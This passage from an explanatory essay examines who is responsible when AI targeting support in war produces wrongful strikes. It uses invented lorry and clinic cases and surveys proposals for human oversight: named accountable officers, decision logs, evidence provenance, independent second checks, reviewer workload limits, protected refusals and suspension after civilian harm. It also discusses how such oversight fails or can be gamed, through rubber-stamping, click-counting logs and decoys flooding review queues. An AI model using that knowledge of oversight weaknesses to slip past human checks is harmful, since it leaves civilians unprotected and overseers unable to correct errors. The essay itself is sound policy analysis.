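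### Four gaps and many hands

Most of the debate is about whether anyone deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the gap in blame is only one of at least four connected gaps, and that closing one often means attending to the others. The table applies these gaps to the lorry and assumes that the army keeps its file secret.

| Gap | What is missing | The lorry case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The reviewer has a good excuse for missing the pipe and the analyst perhaps a partial one, but the commander has a weak one |
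| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The analyst can explain trusting the label, but none of the three can explain why the model produced it |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain the decision to a public body | Legislators cannot see the file, and the supplier keeps its methods private |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm, and are able to do it | Nobody in the army asked how the model handled farm vehicles |

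A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Software that explains its labels would help the analyst give reasons, but a reviewer with five seconds couldn't use the explanation. A compensation fund would pay the driver's family even if nobody was at fault, but might not give anyone a reason to check the next lorry more carefully. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that one such measure is enough "solutionism".

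They also point out that gaps in culpability are older than machine learning. In large organisations, many people can each contribute a little to a harm, and nobody seems to have done enough to deserve blame for all of it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The analyst relied on the reviewer to catch mistakes, the reviewer assumed the analyst had looked properly, and the commander relied on both.

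One answer is that the three officers share the responsibility. Each can still be fully responsible, just as two people who push a car off a cliff together can both be. Adding a second reviewer wouldn't have made the analyst's carelessness any less serious. Each officer answers for what they contributed and could have done differently. The analyst confirmed an unclear picture, and the reviewer at most kept quiet about an empty check. The commander removed the pictures and then treated the reviewer's confirmation as evidence. I​t is the commander who bears the most blame, because only the commander could see how the checks fitted together and change them.

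Some philosophers would go further and hold everyone whose actions led to the death responsible, whether or not they were at fault. They would not blame or punish anyone; the aim would be to give the whole network a reason to take more care. This might improve the next decision, but it would treat the officer who removed the pictures the same as the officer who never saw one. Responsibility could also fall on the army as a body, since it can form judgements and control what its members do. The army wrote the procedures and chose the supplier, so it makes sense to hold it responsible as well, but not instead of the commander, who could then use the institution to avoid answering for the decision.

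### Can someone accept responsibility in advance?

If unpredictable systems make it hard to assign responsibility afterwards, someone could accept it beforehand. One proposal for autonomous weapons calls this a "moral gambit". The people who design or deploy such a weapon know it may do something nobody intended. They hope it won't, but agree to take the blame if it does. They must agree voluntarily and fully understand the risks, so an army can't impose the gambit through a duty rota or attach it to a rank. Under a looser version, "blank check" responsibility, a senior official would accept responsibility in exchange for the prestige of the post.

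The analyst and the reviewer couldn't have taken the gambit, because nobody had told them the error rate. The commander could have, and the driver's family would then have had someone to question. But a person can agree to take the blame without deserving it. If you guarantee a friend's loan and the friend doesn't pay, you owe the bank even though you did nothing wrong. The commander deserves blame for using an error-prone system without pictures, whether or not the commander took the gambit.

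The proposal permits the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because a person who takes it with a lethal weapon gambles with other people's lives. That limit doesn't automatically extend to decision support, where people can check each target before an attack. But the same objection applies when they approve targets without checking. The commander risked a reprimand for himself, but he also risked the life of the driver, who hadn't agreed to it.

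### The sceptics

Other philosophers deny that the gap is a reason to reject autonomous weapons in principle. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, sets out the argument in order to reject it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* makes the same case, objecting that the argument rests on an incoherent idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a fair reply, since children make genuine decisions for which they aren't fully responsible. But the objection works well against anyone who says that the model "decided" to kill the driver, because people chose its training pictures, bought it, and determined what actions a label would justify.

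Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI may cause some harm for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this is new or always objectionable. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise the argument, we accept that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller hold that a society may use a risky technology if it reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and keeps failures as rare as is technically feasible.

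Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this could leave engineers to decide how much risk is acceptable, when the public should have a say. The comparison with bridges has another problem in war, because people who live near a bridge share in its benefits and can often vote for the officials who inspect it, and the lorry driver could do neither. He might still have been safer if the army used AI than if it relied on tired analysts alone, but the army would need to show that its system reduced the danger to people like him.

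The sceptics are right that some deaths are nobody's fault. Suppose the army had tested its model on farm vehicles, given everyone a clear picture and plenty of time, and sought a second source. If the pipe still looked exactly like a row of rockets, nobody would deserve blame for the driver's death, just as nobody would if an attentive soldier using binoculars had made the same mistake.

But an army can't explain a steady stream of such deaths this way. If the army knows that its procedure lets through 100 false nominations in every 900 approvals, the officers who keep using the procedure are choosing to accept those errors, even though they can't predict which lorry will be next. Each death may look like an accident on its own, but the officers are still responsible for deciding that this many accidents were acceptable, and they owe the families their reasons.

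## How can accountability be built into shared decisions?

An army that waits until after a wrongful strike to decide who owes the families an explanation will struggle to give one, because the software may have changed and everyone who handled the file can blame someone else. Most proposed remedies give people duties, information and time before a strike, or preserve evidence of what they did with them.

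The most general scheme, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk, and judges it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. A reviewer who is there only to sign would fail that test. The scheme separates three layers of oversight. In real time, someone corrects or stops a single output, such as one nomination. At the systemic layer, people study many outputs together and retrain the model or change the procedure. At the compliance layer, officials enforce laws and contracts. An analyst can correct one false label, but someone at the systemic layer has to discover that the model mislabels every lorry carrying pipe.

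To notice a problem, overseers need the right information, a screen on which they can spot it, and the knowledge to interpret it. To act, they need authority, skill, willingness and a remedy available in time. The people preparing the strike apparently lacked the right information, because the 2019 note about the school in Minab was stored where they didn't see it.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template showed that two overseers might each leave the work to the other. The template can therefore identify possible weaknesses, but the trials didn't measure whether fewer errors got through, and none of them was military.

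### Name someone for each stage

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) divides a system's life into planning, design, development and deployment. Planners should identify the legal obligations, designers should make the system auditable, developers should test it, and operators should learn the law as well as how to use the system. If an army names a person responsible for each task, it is harder for everyone to assume that someone else is doing it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares several bills, including one from Senator Adam Schiff that would require a designated commander to answer for each engagement or class of engagements.

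Naming a commander as accountable isn't enough, because others make important choices earlier. Davidovic told Small Wars Journal (2026) that developers have a responsibility for the actions of any AI system they create. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI system to at least one identified legal person, though it lists defence use among the scheme's limits.

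A register of names takes few resources, but someone has to update it as officers change posts. It is also unfair to the people listed if they lack the power to do their jobs. Someone clearly needs to be responsible for checking that a system allows real oversight before a programme moves from planning to execution. Lugo and Davis found no fixed step for this check in the Pentagon's main rules for buying software.

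### Keep a record of what people saw

The Senate's draft defence bill and Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would both require records of how a system selected targets. Kelly's bill would also require records of what the system's operators did. Just Security objects that the Senate bills give little detail on what information investigators would need to reconstruct a decision or explain it to the civilians it affected.

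A useful log would preserve the screen as the reviewer saw it, the software version, the images the reviewer opened, any warnings, and a one-sentence reason for approval. Without a copy of the screen, investigators can't tell whether a reviewer ignored a warning or never received it. That question remains open in the accounts of Minab.

The log should cover senior people too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes treating records of who approved a deployment, and which risks they waived, as first-class evidence. In the lorry case, such a record would show that the commander had removed the pictures from the reviewers' files.

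Both bills would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and Kelly's would model it on aviation safety reporting. Under his bill, staff would have to report a system that selected a target against the commander's intent, even if no attack followed. The army could then learn from errors that reviewers caught. All this takes up reviewers' time, and the repository would be very attractive to enemy spies.

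### Show where the information came from and how old it is

Leah West, a Canadian national security lawyer and former army officer, lists five things a commander should know before relying on AI for targeting in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*:

1. how many people and objects of doubtful status are in the area
2. how well the system tells military targets from civilian ones
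3. how often its data change, and how it weighs new information against old
4. how strongly its settings favour leaving ambiguous targets alone
5. whether it can exclude places such as schools and hospitals

A briefing can cover most of this, but reviewers also need the source and date of the evidence for each nomination, and some indication of how much to trust it.

A single confidence score is a poor guide. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a format for recording decisions that involve AI agents, gives the example of a simulated flood rescue. A forecast for one route has a reported success score of 0.92, but the conditions are very unlike those in which the model is reliable, so the rules forbid anyone to clear the route for use for now. The record also states that a current observation of the route is missing and suggests sending a drone to get it. The example is only an illustration, but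 the idea would suit targeting, where an analyst would learn far more from a note that there has been no image since 2019 and a new one should be requested than from a score of "91% confidence".

Warnings lose their value if nearly every file has one, as may have happened with the Iranian targets. For fixed buildings, it would be safer to block the nomination until someone has opened a recent image. That would slow the work, and an army short of drones or satellite time might have to leave some valid targets alone.

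### Require a second check that could contradict the first

In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed that for five years commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported. Missile defence would be exempt.

The bill might not have saved the school in Minab. People had probably chosen the target themselves, so the rule might not have applied. Even if it had, the old database entry could have counted as the non-AI source. The second source has to be independent of the first, whether or not a computer produced it.

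Second checks take a lot of time, but an army can concentrate them where errors are most likely. Suppose reviewers have approved 950 nominations, of which 50 are wrong, and a second check takes 20 minutes and catches half of the errors. Checking all 950 would take about 317 hours and prevent 25 wrongful attacks, or nearly 13 hours per attack prevented. If 40 of the errors are among 200 nominated buildings with old records, checking only those buildings would take about 67 hours and prevent 20 wrongful attacks, or a little over three hours per attack prevented.

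### Limit how many nominations one person reviews

Khyati Singh's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) sets three tests for whether a reviewer has real control. The reviewer must be able to explain why the system recommends the target, have enough time for a legal assessment, and be free to reject the recommendation whatever its score. To ensure reviewers have enough time, an army could measure how long a proper check takes and assign each reviewer no more targets than they can check in a shift. None of the Senate bills that Just Security reviewed addresses the pace of operations, and Just Security notes that the American military tends to resist limits on it.

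A limit might be less of a burden than commanders fear. According to a sworn declaration by a Pentagon official, xAI's Grok chatbot contributed to Maven workflows that helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Checking every target for 20 minutes would have taken 667 hours of work. Twenty-eight people could do that in four days if each spent six hours a day on reviews, and 56 could check every target twice. Finding them could be hard because targeting specialists are in short supply, but Maven has more than 100,000 users.

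Research on military teams suggests ways to reduce the work. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (Jurriaan van Diggelen, 2023) describes control as something that several people exercise over time. Before the operation, for example, a commander might bar a system from nominating buildings in towns, which leaves analysts fewer hard cases. During the operation, software and people can share tasks according to reusable "team design patterns". In one pattern, the machine does routine work until a person notices that a moral decision is needed and takes over. Software might also detect morally sensitive cases and pass them to a person.

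That last arrangement would let reviewers concentrate on difficult nominations, but they would probably look less carefully at anything the software didn't flag, as some Central Command staff reportedly did with Maven. Van Diggelen presents the research as a first step towards standards and says no single solution exists.

### Let reviewers refuse without penalty

A reviewer who has the evidence and the time may still approve a doubtful target to avoid trouble. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity goals can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Kelly's bill would let operators report concerns about a system's reliability or its screens "without fear of reprisal". That would protect someone who complains about the software, but not necessarily someone who refuses a particular target.

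A stronger rule would let any reviewer put a nomination on hold. A superior could overrule the reviewer, but would have to sign for the decision and record the reason. If the reviewer turned out to be right, the superior could hardly claim not to have known about the risk.

Some refusals will be wrong and will spare real military targets. The army could ask a second team to examine a sample of refusals to find out how often this happens. Protecting people who refuse in good faith and later prove mistaken need not weaken discipline, which West considers essential. In her account, a disciplined soldier refuses an unlawful order, and units should respond to breaches promptly and predictably.

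### Test and retrain after every important change

West argues that the law forbids commanders to rely on a system that distinguishes targets less well than the people available to them, and requires them, where feasible, to use a system that does better. To apply that rule, an army has to test its people as well as its software. Schiff's bill would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence.

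Testing has to continue after the system enters service. West recommends what the law professor Peter Margulies calls "dynamic diligence", in which the unit monitors the system, tests it regularly, reviews its performance after operations and keeps the ability to shut it down. Like the ICRC, Assaad and Dorsey want a new legal review when a system's use changes, as Maven's did when its operators adapted it from video analysis to targeting.

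Kelly's bill ties retraining to software updates and would regularly assess whether operators can still identify targets by hand. Those assessments seem wise, since Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that doctors may lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies. Retesting would delay updates, including those that fix dangerous faults. An army could install those urgent updates after a shorter set of tests and restrict the system's use until it had completed the rest.

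### Pause and investigate after grave civilian harm

Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public account of the system's role. He compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than its operators have agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new versions until they have found and fixed the problem.

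The rule addresses the failure to learn from a mistake while the same procedure is still producing targets. It would have come too late to protect the school, but when the preliminary finding became public on March 11, about two-thirds of the 38-day campaign remained. A pause could have given staff time to look for other buildings with outdated entries.

No army appears to have tried such a rule. The nearest parallel may be aviation, where regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after a second fatal crash. Airlines had other planes to fly, but an army might have to return to slower or less accurate methods during a war. An enemy could also fake evidence of a massacre to get a system suspended.

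Legislators can limit these drawbacks by defining Hudson's phrase "comparable missions" narrowly. After Minab, the suspension could have covered planned strikes on buildings with old records, without affecting missile defence. An independent panel could decide within a day or two whether the evidence was credible. The army could resume the strikes once it had checked the records, without waiting for the full inquiry.

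### An accountability map for one building

Assaad and Dorsey call for researchers to map the decision points in targeting and clarify what commanders do at each. The table does this for an invented case. In 2019, an army's staff recorded a two-storey building as an armed group's radio station. The group left in 2022 and a clinic moved in. In 2026, the clinic has a new rooftop aerial for its ambulances. An AI system detects the aerial and vehicles arriving at night, and nominates the building for attack.

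| Role | Information held | Power to stop the strike | Record left | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's engineer | Tests included few medical buildings | None after delivery | Test report | Purchasing office |
| Official who approved the system | The test report | Can bar its use on buildings in towns | Approval and the risks accepted | Army's testing office |
| Database manager | Nobody has checked the entry since 2019 | None | Date of last check | Intelligence agency |
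| Analyst | Aerial, night traffic, confidence score | Can reject the nomination | Images opened and reason for approval | Head of targeting |
| Second reviewer | The analyst's file | Can return the file | A tick beside "confirmed" | Nobody |
| Legal adviser | A summary that says "radio station" | None, but can advise against it | Written advice | Senior lawyer |
| Commander | Summary, legal advice and casualty estimate | Can refuse or wait | Signed order | Higher headquarters |
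| Aircrew | Coordinates and a few minutes of live video | Can break off the attack | Cockpit recording | Squadron |
| Damage assessor | Pictures of the ruins | None | Damage report | Civilian-harm office |

The engineer and the database manager have the information most likely to save the clinic, but they can't stop the strike, and the commander, who can, sees only a summary. The army could address this by making the software block any nomination that relies on an entry more than a year old and show the analyst the engineer's warning.

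The second reviewer adds almost nothing by checking the analyst's file, because it contains no sign of the clinic. The army should give the reviewer a different source, such as a public map, and have someone review the result. The table also omits the senior officer who set the number of targets the staff must approve each day. If that decision left the analyst two minutes for the file, investigators would need a record of the decision.

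No one listed in the table is required to ask whether a lawful strike is wise. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), British doctrine gives that job to a policy adviser, while the legal adviser considers whether the law allows the strike. A policy adviser might ask what the town would think of the attack, and learn about the clinic in the process.

A clinic's staff know best what their building is, but they have no assigned role in the decision to attack it. An army can accept coordinates from hospitals and aid groups, but those coordinates have to reach the people planning and carrying out attacks. American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015, although the organization had already given them its coordinates.

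The last column is also weak, because most of the reviewers belong to the organisation that ordered the strike. The civilian-harm office may exist only on paper. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reported that members of Congress accused the Pentagon in May 2026 of gutting its civilian-harm programme. The Pentagon's inspector general had found that it had begun to shut the programme down despite a legal duty to maintain it. Just Security adds that the inspector general's political independence is in doubt.

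### Can delay cost lives?

Delaying a strike for an extra check can lead to deaths if the target is a real launcher and fires in the meantime. Suppose a target nominated as a launcher has a 10% chance of being something else, and striking it by mistake would kill eight civilians. An hour's check that catches three-quarters of these errors would save 0.6 lives on average (0.1 × 0.75 × 8). Suppose also that a real launcher has a 2% chance of firing within the hour and killing 20 people. Waiting would then lead to 0.36 deaths on average (0.9 × 0.02 × 20), so the check is worthwhile. If the chance of firing is 10%, waiting would lead to 1.8 deaths on average, and the commander has a strong reason to act sooner.

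Real commanders would have to guess at these numbers, and the calculation doesn't settle what the law permits, but it does show why the same delay shouldn't apply to every target. A radio station that has been on a target list for seven years can usually wait another hour. For an imminent attack, an army could allow a shorter check, provided that the commander records what made the case urgent, because staff under pressure could otherwise call almost anything urgent.

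### Can records and explanations make oversight worse?

Reviewers who know that the software counts the images they open may open them without looking. After a disaster, their army can then cite the log to claim that everyone followed the procedure. It can also use the log to blame a junior analyst for spending only 40 seconds on a file, even though a senior officer had allowed just 30 seconds per file.

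These are good reasons to keep records of staffing and deadlines alongside the log of analysts' clicks, and to let people outside the chain of command examine them all. Outside reviewers could check a sample of approved files to see whether the evidence supported the decision. That would show whether opening a picture had done any good, which can't be learned from a log that records only that someone opened it. Without a log, an army can still blame the analyst, who would have less evidence for a defense.

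Explanations carry a different danger, because they may make the analyst more certain about a nomination that is still wrong. This could happen if the screen highlights the aerial with a note that it resembles those at known radio stations. Gaube and colleagues caution that explanations don't guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. They cite one experiment in which non-specialist doctors benefited from correct, explained advice about X-rays, and another in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice about whom to hire.

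It is safer to show reviewers the original evidence and ask them what would prove the nomination wrong. For the clinic, a good answer might be "ambulances outside" or "a sign on the door", either of which the analyst could look for. Singh's first test also helps, because it requires reviewers to know what the system can't distinguish. An analyst who can't say whether the model recognises clinics should not be reassured when it doesn't flag one.

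### What if the enemy accepts no such limits?

An enemy that skips these checks may strike first and hit more targets. But the Geneva Conventions bind states "in all circumstances", so an enemy's violations don't release an army from its duty to verify targets. An army may drop a particular measure, such as the second reviewer, if it can meet its legal duties another way.

Summers accepts that Western armies can't keep their current form of oversight when decisions are made at machine speed, but he wants them to redesign it because good oversight gives them a strategic advantage. Even a lawful strike can divide allies or lead local people to stop sharing intelligence with an army. His argument is strongest for a coalition that depends on such cooperation. A country fighting off an invasion also gains nothing by bombing a clinic, but it may reasonably accept more risk to keep up with its attacker.

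An enemy could also exploit the checks. If each reviewer can handle only 18 nominations a shift, hundreds of cheap decoys could fill the queue and hide the real launchers. The army would need reserve reviewers and a way to move the most dangerous targets to the front of the queue. Dropping the checks would be a poor defence, because the army would then fire its missiles at the decoys.
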